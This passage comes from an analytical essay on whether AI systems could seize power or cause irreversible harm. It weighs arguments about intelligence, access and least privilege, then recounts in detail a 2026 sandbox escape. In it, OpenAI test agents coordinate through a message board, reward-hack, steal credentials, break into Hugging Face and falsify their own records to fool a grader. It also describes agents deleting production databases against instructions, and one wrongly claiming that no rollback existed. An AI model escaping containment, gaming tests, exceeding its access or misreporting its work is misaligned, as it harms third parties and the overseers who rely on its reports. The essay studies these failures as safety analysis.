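Patel's evidence about leaders comes entirely from humans, whose differences in intelligence may be small compared with the gap between a person and a future AI system. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. For example, height matters in basketball, but it is a poor guide to which professional players score the most points, because nearly all of them are tall.

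A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

r′ = rk ÷ √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation between intelligence and power across the full range of intelligence, and k is the spread of intelligence in the group under study, as a fraction of the full spread. The result, r′, is the correlation that a researcher would find in that group. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, but the researcher's group varies only 30% as widely as the full population:

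r′ = (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ √(1 − 0.36 + 0.36 × 0.09) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.22

Intelligence would look almost irrelevant to a researcher who studied only this group, although it mattered a great deal overall.

The formula also works for wider ranges. If people and AI systems together varied three times as widely in intelligence as people alone, a correlation of 0.6 among people would rise to about 0.91. This assumes that, across the whole range, each extra unit of intelligence brings the same average gain in power, and that luck and other factors matter equally. Nobody has observed how much power a vastly superhuman system would gain. Even the most intelligent candidate can win only one presidency, so the returns to intelligence might diminish.

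Even if intelligence and power were strongly correlated, the most powerful people would usually not be the most intelligent. Suppose both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.6. People with one-in-a-million power would then have, on average, only one-in-460 intelligence. About 18 million people alive today would be at least that intelligent, and nearly all of them would have far less power. Patel's observation about physicists is therefore what we would expect even if intelligence were a major source of power.

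None of this refutes Patel's explanation of how people become powerful, because we can't tell from a correlation whether intelligent people gain power by outwitting others or because voters, investors and employers choose to trust them. If trust is the main reason, an AI system far more intelligent than any person might still have to wait for people to choose it.

### When one AI system is a whole organisation

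Patel's evidence about groups may help the capability argument. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a developer can run thousands of nearly identical copies of a model. Human organisations have to combine the talents of different people, and power tends to go to whoever is best at directing the others. Every AI copy could have both a physicist's understanding of nature and a politician's understanding of people, and the copies might share a goal from the start.

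If countries become powerful because they contain many capable people who cooperate, a company could reproduce much of that advantage with AI systems in a data centre. Karnofsky's calculation above illustrates the possible scale. Britain's empire also supports Patel's argument less well than it first appears, because Britain needed the loyalty of its own sailors and soldiers but not the trust of the people it conquered. A large enough group with better technology can sometimes take power from people without their consent.

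Copies of an AI system solve the problem of cooperation inside the organisation, but the system still has to deal with people outside it. Skill can help someone gain authority, but a person becomes a judge, a general or a company director only because other people recognise the appointment, and they can stop recognising it. A bank can freeze an account, and soldiers can refuse an order. An AI system might overcome these obstacles by deceiving or paying people, as the capability argument supposes, but its position would then last only as long as the deception or the money.

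Copies of a model would also share a reputation. If someone catches one copy stealing, customers have good reason to suspect all the others, because they came from the same training. That makes a workforce of copies easier to discredit than a human one, where the company can dismiss the thief and keep everyone else.

Patel's automated firms might avoid much of this difficulty. A successful company already has money, contracts and legal standing, and can acquire more without deceiving anyone. Over time it also gains employees, shareholders and customers who would lose out if a court closed it. A system with bad goals at the centre of such a firm would have all of these advantages. The process would probably be slow, and people could reverse it at many points, but they might not want to until the company had become too important to shut down.

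### When AI systems gain power, do people lose it?

Even an AI system that gained enormous power would not necessarily take it away from people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that the usual argument therefore needs further premises, such as that humanity would end up disempowered, or that a superhuman system could best protect its power by killing or enslaving people. The philosopher Adam Bales examines the step from AI power to human disempowerment in detail in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024).

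Bales distinguishes "power to", the capacity to do many different things, from "power over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. Writers often argue that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. That argument concerns "power to", which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, while the patients also become more capable. Even "power over" need not be harmful. A good basketball coach has power over the players and uses it, with their consent, to help them.

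People could lose power in three ways, according to Bales:

| Form | What people lose | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control | AI systems force people to work, or prevent them from building rival systems |
| Incapacitation | The ability to build a good everyday life | AI systems take the resources that people need for food and shelter |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the direction of civilisation | AI systems control the rest of the galaxy while people keep most of the Earth |

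An AI system might seek power over people because their work is useful or because they could switch it off. These are reasons to dominate people only if the system's abilities fall within what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weak system could not control people, and an extremely strong one would neither need their labour nor be threatened by their resistance. If AI improves gradually, some systems should pass through this zone, but Bales notes that a system might stop dominating people once its abilities exceed it, in which case the loss of control would be severe but not permanent.

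Force may also be a poor strategy for an AI system. Bales, like Understanding AI, thinks people might fight back with the help of other AI systems, so paying people could be cheaper and safer. Countries often trade for the same reason. However, Bales cites research finding that trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one of the others. A rich AI system could also use trade to dominate people, by putting economic pressure on those who depended on it.

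An AI system could incapacitate people without trying to control them, by taking the land, energy and materials they need. Whether it would do so depends largely on its goals. If a company tells a trading system to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, the system always has a reason to acquire more, whereas a system asked only for advice about one trade within the next minute does not. Many systems with modest goals could still use up the world's resources together, but Bales mostly sets that possibility aside.

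Bales lists ten claims that would make radical disempowerment more likely, including that AI systems will have broad goals, that they will outnumber people, and that people will voluntarily hand them substantial power. Not all ten need to be true. If all ten were, Bales thinks Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have a fairly strong case. But Bales considers the existing arguments for the claims speculative and leaves the matter unsettled.

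The analysis covers only AI systems that seek power. The finance ministry's system in the earlier example doesn't, but it could still do lasting damage if officials followed its advice and the banks collapsed as a result. Narrow goals protect people against power-seeking, but much less against mistakes by a system that people have already given too much authority.

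## The case that access granted by people drives the danger

An AI system may not need great skill or wealth to do harm if people have already connected it to something important. A mediocre model that controls a dam's floodgates could flood a town with one wrong command. Without outside connections, even a brilliant model can only give its user bad advice. Access is also easier to control than ability, because developers cannot yet choose a model's abilities precisely, but whoever installs it decides which accounts and machines it can use.

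### Apollo Research's framework

Stix and colleagues turned this idea into advice for governments and companies. Their framework starts with the deployment context, the combination of a task and the place where the system performs it. The armed forces might use one model to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets, but only the targeting model is in what the group calls a high-stakes context, where a failure would do severe damage and complexity or lack of time makes it likely to spread. The group's examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. They would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

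The next step is to remove every affordance and permission that the task doesn't require. The group gives the example of an imaginary email assistant whose owner plans to give it internet access and permission to delete messages. The assistant needs neither, since it can answer emails without browsing the web and tidy the inbox by archiving. It could also attach any file on the computer to an outgoing message, so the owner might limit it to a single folder or approve each email before it is sent.

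Stix and colleagues say a framework based on capabilities and propensities (what a system tends to do in practice) would be ideal, but nobody knows enough to build one. Researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, including whether it would need to self-replicate. They also lack agreed thresholds. For AI research, Anthropic set its threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind based its own on how much a model had sped up AI progress. Several moderate capabilities might also be dangerous together even if none is dangerous alone.

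These are good reasons to start with access. A company can remove an agent's permission to delete messages today, whereas the argument over thresholds may take years. But these reasons don't show that capabilities matter less.

### One model, three sets of permissions

Suppose a city archive holds 2 million digital records, adds 4,000 a day and makes a backup every night. Staff ask an agent to deal with duplicates, and it wrongly concludes that every record is one. The model and its mistake are the same in each row of this invented example:

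| The agent may | What happens | Worst permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Read records | It gives staff a list of 2 million supposed duplicates | None, unless staff act on the list |
| Read and delete records | It empties the archive, and staff restore last night's backup | 4,000 records |
| Read and delete records and backups | It empties the archive and destroys every backup | 2 million records |

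If the agent makes this mistake once in every 10,000 jobs and has the right to delete backups, the archive loses an average of 200 records per job. A model that is ten times more reliable would reduce that loss to 20. Keeping the original model but withdrawing the right to delete backups would reduce it to 0.4.

Read-only access isn't always safe, because an agent that can also send messages could leak private records, and nobody can reliably take back a leak. The example also holds capability fixed, so it can't show that capability is unimportant. A more skilled model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it might also be able to find the password to the backups.

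It is often unclear which permissions to remove. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, suggest finding them by working backwards from a model's wrong answers on realistic test questions. In their illustration, an analyst with secret clearance asks an AI system to summarise notes from a top-secret briefing, and some lines have no classification marking. Three of the four possible answers are wrong, and two of those could reveal top-secret material. Removing two of the system's ten permissions, the right to add markings to the notes and the right to use unmarked lines in a summary, blocks all three wrong answers. The system can still give the correct answer by leaving those lines out and proposing markings for a person to review.

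Pistillo and colleagues assume that something will enforce these limits, but enforcing them is difficult here because the system has to read the unmarked lines to propose markings for them. It might ignore an instruction not to use those lines in the summary. A real barrier would need two separate runs, and the run that writes the summary would never receive the unmarked lines.

### The "state of vulnerability"

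Stix and colleagues expect careful limits on access to erode. They predict that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People might create this state by giving a system broad permissions in a high-stakes setting, or the system might create it by getting around its restrictions.

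Misalignment could trigger a loss of control, and so could what the group calls a "pure malfunction", an error in a system whose goals are fine. In one of their examples, older GPT models were asked about a very rare string of text and explained the word "distribute" instead. The group argues that nobody could prove in advance that even a well-aligned system would never malfunction during its years of service. They therefore think that a state of vulnerability would probably end in a loss of control unless safeguards prevented it indefinitely.

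"Eventually" may be a very long time, however. If a vulnerable system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance that it has caused one passes 50% after 69 years. At 0.1% a year, that takes almost 700 years. But with 1,000 independent systems, each with a 0.1% annual chance, the probability of at least one disaster in a single year is 63%. The group doesn't estimate the annual chance or the number of systems, so their argument supports caution, but we can't judge from it how urgent the problem is.

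The malfunction argument is most convincing when a single wrong action can cause the disaster. A glitch could open a floodgate or delete an archive, but it is very unlikely to produce the long series of correct decisions that a takeover like Sable's would need. Misalignment is a much more plausible cause of that kind of disaster. The group's definition of vulnerability also includes sufficient capability, so even under the leading framework for the access view, access isn't enough by itself.

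### When every part works as designed

A disaster can happen without a malfunction. Suppose a company sets one program to delete backups more than 30 days old and another to pause new backups during a system upgrade. If the upgrade takes 31 days, no backups are left, even though both programs followed their instructions.

Safety engineers look for such problems with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on an accident model called STAMP, in which an accident happens when whoever controls a process fails to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI.

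An analyst starts by listing the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then maps who controls what and how they learn what is happening. The next step is to look for control actions that would be unsafe, of which there are four kinds. For an emergency shutdown of an AI system that manages a power grid, they might look like this:

- Operators don't shut the system down when they need to.
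- They shut it down unnecessarily and cause a blackout.
- They shut it down too late.
- They turn it back on before fixing the fault.

Finally, the analyst works out why each one might happen. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system may act too quickly for people to respond, so the operators have to predict what it will do and may get it wrong. Operators may also see that they should shut a system down but refuse, even though they are able to, because a business or public service depends on it.

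The study covers only a simple arrangement, in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system already in operation. It leaves out interactions between AI agents. Its worked example, an agent that flags bomb threats for an intelligence agency, is hypothetical. The study gives a useful list of possible causes but doesn't estimate how common they are.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) raises a related problem for Apollo Research's framework, arguing that permissions can be dangerous in combination even if each looks harmless alone. An agent might have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve another agent's request for it. A list of permissions can also miss influence over people, such as the finance ministry adviser's influence in the earlier example.

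### Khlaaf's comparison with nuclear plants

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants. These plants often "air gap" their systems, physically cutting them off from the internet. AI companies more often rely on sandboxes, environments that software keeps separate from everything else. Khlaaf told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She said the one from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face was not truly sealed, because it let them connect to a service for downloading software. In an interview quoted in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Khlaaf said that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the intrusion, and objected to describing the models as having autonomy or intent.

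Khlaaf is probably right that a physically isolated test would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. But a much weaker model would probably not have escaped the same sandbox, because escaping required finding a flaw that nobody knew about. The intrusion therefore depended on both the network connection and the agents' skill in exploiting it.

The comparison is also easier to apply to some systems than others. A reactor can generate electricity without the internet, and a company can run a dangerous test on isolated machines if it accepts the inconvenience. But an agent that books flights or answers customers' emails has to be online to do its job, so companies have to choose which connections to allow and how closely to watch them.

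### Access that nobody granted

The main objection to this view is that a capable enough system could get access nobody gave it, for example by stealing a password, exploiting a flaw or persuading an employee to approve a request. Stix and colleagues accept this, and present their framework as a way to reduce risk now and in the near future. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company tries to patch the holes its models find, but that nobody can patch everything "a creative AI can do".

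*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) offers the reply that no agent, however clever, can misuse a credential, such as a password or digital key, that a company never issues. That is true, but a company's network usually contains many other credentials that belong to employees and other programs. Withholding one from the agent helps only if the agent can't find another way to the same records.

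A more modest reply is that barriers take time to overcome, and each attempt gives people a chance to notice. If defenders have a chance d of detecting the system at each of n barriers, then:

Chance of passing every barrier unnoticed = (1 − d)ⁿ

If each barrier has a 30% chance of detecting a system, the system would get past five barriers unnoticed about 17% of the time and past ten about 3% of the time. The delays these barriers cause are especially valuable because they come before the damage starts.

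The formula assumes that the barriers are independent. If one stolen administrator password opens all ten, they amount to a single barrier. It also assumes that someone is watching, and the OpenAI employee told Booth that the company didn't monitor models under evaluation by default. Even defenders who are watching may be too slow. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quoted a warning that organisations no longer have time to detect and investigate an attack before it does damage. Extra barriers would help only if an alarm leads to a quick shutdown.

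### The pressure to widen permissions

Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access its task requires. Computer scientists call this rule the principle of least privilege, and it dates from the 1970s. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes it the first of ten principles for managing AI agents, and cites similar advice from government bodies in Singapore, the United States and China. The report also notes that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation.

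Organisations often ignored the principle of least privilege even before they had AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Agents may make the problem worse. The paper also cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases.

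Commercial incentives help explain why people grant agents so much access. People want agents because they can handle unexpected tasks, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that this tempts developers to give them a wide range of tools and credentials at the start. Someone complains when a job fails because the agent lacks a permission, but an unnecessary permission causes no trouble until there is an accident. The Singapore companion report quotes Huawei Cloud's advice to users of the popular agent OpenClaw "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time", which suggests that many users do.

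Stix and colleagues expect companies and armed forces to give AI systems wider permissions as the models improve, because those that hold back could fall behind their rivals. Barrett and colleagues write that organisations may relax their safeguards after a period without accidents, even if the lack of accidents was luck.

Companies also face some commercial pressure to be cautious. The Singapore report says that doubts about the reliability and security of agents are slowing their adoption, so a company that could show its agents were safe might win customers. Restrictions could also become less inconvenient. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, with stricter rules in areas such as healthcare and infrastructure. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* goes further, proposing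 a new set of permissions for every task. That was impractical for human employees, but an agent's instructions arrive as text, which software could read to work out the permissions.

Such software can make mistakes too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated request could obtain broader access than the user intended. It also recommends measuring both how often these tools stop attacks and how often they block legitimate actions. If a tool keeps interrupting legitimate work, employees will be tempted to turn it off.

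## Can an AI break into computer systems without money or helpers?

An AI can break into computer systems without money or helpers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing them, had no money, legal standing or human accomplices. But they had a lot of computing power and an unusually permissive test environment, and working out how much each of these mattered takes some care.

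The test, called ExploitGym, measures hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and some ran for days. To measure the models' full ability, it turned off the filters that normally stop them from dangerous hacking. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection. However, the agents could all install software from a shared package service inside OpenAI, and that service was connected to the internet.

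### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the trouble to training runs in May. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By May 26, they were also using it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both problems that month.

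On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' heavy traffic knocked the package service offline, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages, and resumed the tests on July 7. Less than a day later, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

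| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 9 | Agents take the first action of the campaign that Hugging Face later recovered |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service |
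| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity in its own network |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on Saturday, July 11. The agents gained administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of linked computers) less than 13 hours after they first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server.

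Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial AI models refused to examine the attack records because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. This left the defenders' AI more restricted than the attackers' until the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers. It then finished the analysis in hours, and says this work would usually take days.

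OpenAI took much longer to understand what was happening. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. It connected the intrusion to the agents on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. This was 69 days after the first message. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but each time they either let the activity continue or fixed the immediate security problem without realising what the agents were doing.

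### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) added in a July 28 update to its first disclosure that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services.

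Hugging Face found no evidence that the AI agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the only customer-facing data they compromised was in five datasets with solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

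The agents also got deep into OpenAI's own research network, which shows why stopping agents quickly matters as well as detecting them quickly. The alert came at 12:03 on July 19, but OpenAI didn't begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of a machine outside their sandbox. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

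### Why they did it

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by unintended means. Most examples are mundane, such as looking up the answer on a public website. In a more elaborate case during training, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during training runs that contributed to the incident.

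Tasks that seemed impossible gave the agents a strong reason to cheat. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up only 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up far more often than the others:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be exploited in the intended way. But there were only 198 tasks that no model had solved, so the estimate may be too high, or earlier models may also have cheated on some of the tasks they solved.

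Within hours of starting the new message board, the agents worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. OpenAI's automated grader checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the grader would also examine their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They then spent days trying to fool that check.

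OpenAI first said, in July, that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the fullest study of their behaviour, found that most were more interested in how the grader worked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the study with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to learn about the grader, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. These figures are rough because an AI system classified the agents' motives and the investigators did not check the results closely. In a later account, OpenAI agreed that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

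These agents were trying to pass a test, whereas arguments about dangerous AI often assume a system that seeks power or has some large goal that power would serve. Training that rewards high scores can accidentally produce the goal of passing tests, and developers train nearly all their models this way. That goal also limited the damage, since wiping Hugging Face's servers would not have raised the agents' scores.

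### How 700 agents came to join in

According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of those ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

The agents divided up the work. One agent, which had taken over another's notes, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents agreed to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, even running for a very long time. The agents also caused plenty of confusion by overwriting each other's work and misidentifying one another.

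The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

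A few agents held back. Some refused to take part at all. Another had a key that could restart or delete running Hugging Face servers and decided not to use it that way, though it continued the intrusion. During the break-in, one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea because it would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

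METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered telling a human, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. OpenAI could fix part of this with little effort by giving agents a way to report problems, although an agent determined to pass its test might not use it.

At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own actions, and at least 96 managed it in small trials. METR found that these agents aimed to deceive the automated grader, and it saw only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a record falsified to deceive a grader can also mislead a human investigator.

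### How far to trust the investigation

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read unredacted transcripts. Outside researchers rarely get this much access to a company's records. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. It chose the dates and agreed to only seven questions, none of which covered its safeguards, its response or how the behaviour had arisen in training. It could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is disclosed there. The investigators could not run the research model that had led the attack.

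There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes described malicious actions too charitably. METR did not catch the agents lying, but says it might not have noticed if they had.

I would therefore treat the counts of motives and qualms as approximate. The evidence for the break-in is much stronger, because Hugging Face reconstructed it from its own records before it knew OpenAI was involved.

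### What the agents had instead of money and allies

The incident is good evidence for the capability view. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software of two companies and combined them into a successful attack, without buying anything or recruiting anyone. When OpenAI closed one route out of the sandbox, they found another within two days. They worked in large numbers, as Karnofsky predicted, and no single agent needed superhuman intelligence. Their judgement was much worse than their hacking skill, since the whole campaign rested on a false belief about how OpenAI would grade them.

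OpenAI's setup helped the models a great deal. The shared package service gave them a way out, and they could use it to communicate without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI had also left out protections that it gives customers. After the incident, it tested how often models attack computer systems outside their task. The rate fell more than 100-fold when the models had the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own results. It also improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the next incident may be harder to catch. Even so, a 100-fold difference with the same models means that skill alone doesn't determine how dangerous an agent is.

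Money, trust and authority mattered less. The agents had no human allies, but they still relied on humans for all three. OpenAI paid for the computing power. The stolen credentials belonged to real users, so Hugging Face's systems treated the agents as authorized users. Some agents also requested access to restricted datasets through the ordinary process, and a few got it.

The agents' lack of power mattered more once people responded. Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, and they could do little about it. One agent assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. OpenAI later shut down the research model and locked away its weights. No customers complained, and no lawyer went to court to keep it running. It would be much harder to shut down a system that ran half of a country's payments.

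The defenders may also have been lucky. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, and by early that day the eleven most important coordinators had all stopped too. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The attack continued for another day with fewer agents, and might have gone much further with all of them.

### What could have been permanent

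Most of the damage was repairable. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt the cluster its agents had taken over. Nobody was hurt, which is one reason the incident fell below the legal reporting thresholds.

The agents copied private code and data, and moved some of it through public web pages and other people's accounts. Nobody can reliably make this information secret again. In this case, the loss mainly affects some test solutions, and researchers can write new tests. If the agents had taken medical records, the patients could not have got their privacy back.

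The agents could have done far more harm if they had deliberately destroyed things. They had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, and at least one could have deleted running servers. Replacing a server is routine, but data would be lost permanently if the agents could also reach and delete every backup. Tampering with public models could also have been very hard to reverse, because Hugging Face cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

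The agents had no reason to do any of this, and a few had scruples about it, but neither a lack of motive nor scruples is a dependable safeguard. The agents also caused the July 4 outage by accident, because too many of them were using the package service at once. A similar accident inside a hospital's network could do more harm than anything these agents did on purpose.

### Why one incident gives no rate

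We can't reliably estimate the probability of a break-in from this incident, because we don't know how many comparable tests companies have run without one. Even if we did, one event would give a very imprecise estimate. If one of 1,000 similar tests had led to a break-in, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, a more than 200-fold range. Counting all 700 agents as separate cases would not help, because they influenced each other through one message board.

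The conditions were also unusual. The test had impossible tasks, weakened safeguards and very large computing budgets, and most of the agents ran on a model trained never to give up. OpenAI calls it "an outlier scenario", which is a fair description of the combination. But hard tasks and persistent agents are both common, and developers are working to make agents more persistent.

Other incidents suggest that the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot also disclosed escapes that summer. Anthropic's agents had left their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR notes in its own investigation that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. In an earlier report on rogue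 deployments, METR documented dozens of cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions.

Such a list shows that escapes happen at several organisations, but not how often. Some companies look harder for these incidents than others, and they may not publish everything they find. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face partly because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and kept good records. A less careful victim might never have found out. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. To estimate a rate, companies would also have to record how many agents they ran, for how long and with what access, including runs in which nothing went wrong.

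## Can an AI destroy data or stop essential services for good?

An AI agent can destroy data for good if it can delete every copy. Since 2025, several agents have deleted live data using access that people had given them or left where they could find it. Unlike the Hugging Face intruders, they didn't have to break in. In the best-documented cases, the owners got their data back because the agent hadn't destroyed every copy. Essential services are harder to stop permanently. Power and computer networks usually return within hours or weeks, but people can die while they are down, and some equipment takes years to replace.

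### Three deletions of live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands anyway, deleting a live database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

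The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually, but a user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed. SaaStr accuses the agent of lying about the backups, but also says that it had no access to Replit's documentation on them, so the claim may have been a mistake. The only figure for the speed of the deletion is the agent's own statement, quoted by Fortune (2025), that it had destroyed months of work "in seconds". This is weak evidence, since the agent had been wrong about the backups.

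On February 26, 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev nearly lost 2.5 years of students' homework and projects, as he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* in his newsletter, alexeyondata. He had asked the agent Claude Code to help move a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems according to a file listing what already exists. That file was on Grigorev's old computer, and without it Terraform started building duplicates of existing systems.

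Grigorev stopped the process, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and fetched the old file so it could compare the two sets. The agent loaded the old file, which listed the live systems of the DataTalks.Club course platform, and then ran a command to destroy everything on the list. The command deleted the database, the servers, the network and the automatic backups.

AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had been planning how to rebuild the records of the current course, but says the older courses "would have been a permanent loss".

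The third case involved PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, Crane, describes the accident, which happened on April 24, 2026. An agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which it assumed belonged only to the test environment. It searched for a credential that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, without realising that it could also delete live data. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone, apparently along with the backups stored with it.

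The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, but when people arrived to collect cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, the hosting company, Railway, still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

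Railway recovered all the data, according to the company's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane had confirmed the data was back. The recovery still took at least 12,000 times as long as the deletion.

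### Why the data survived

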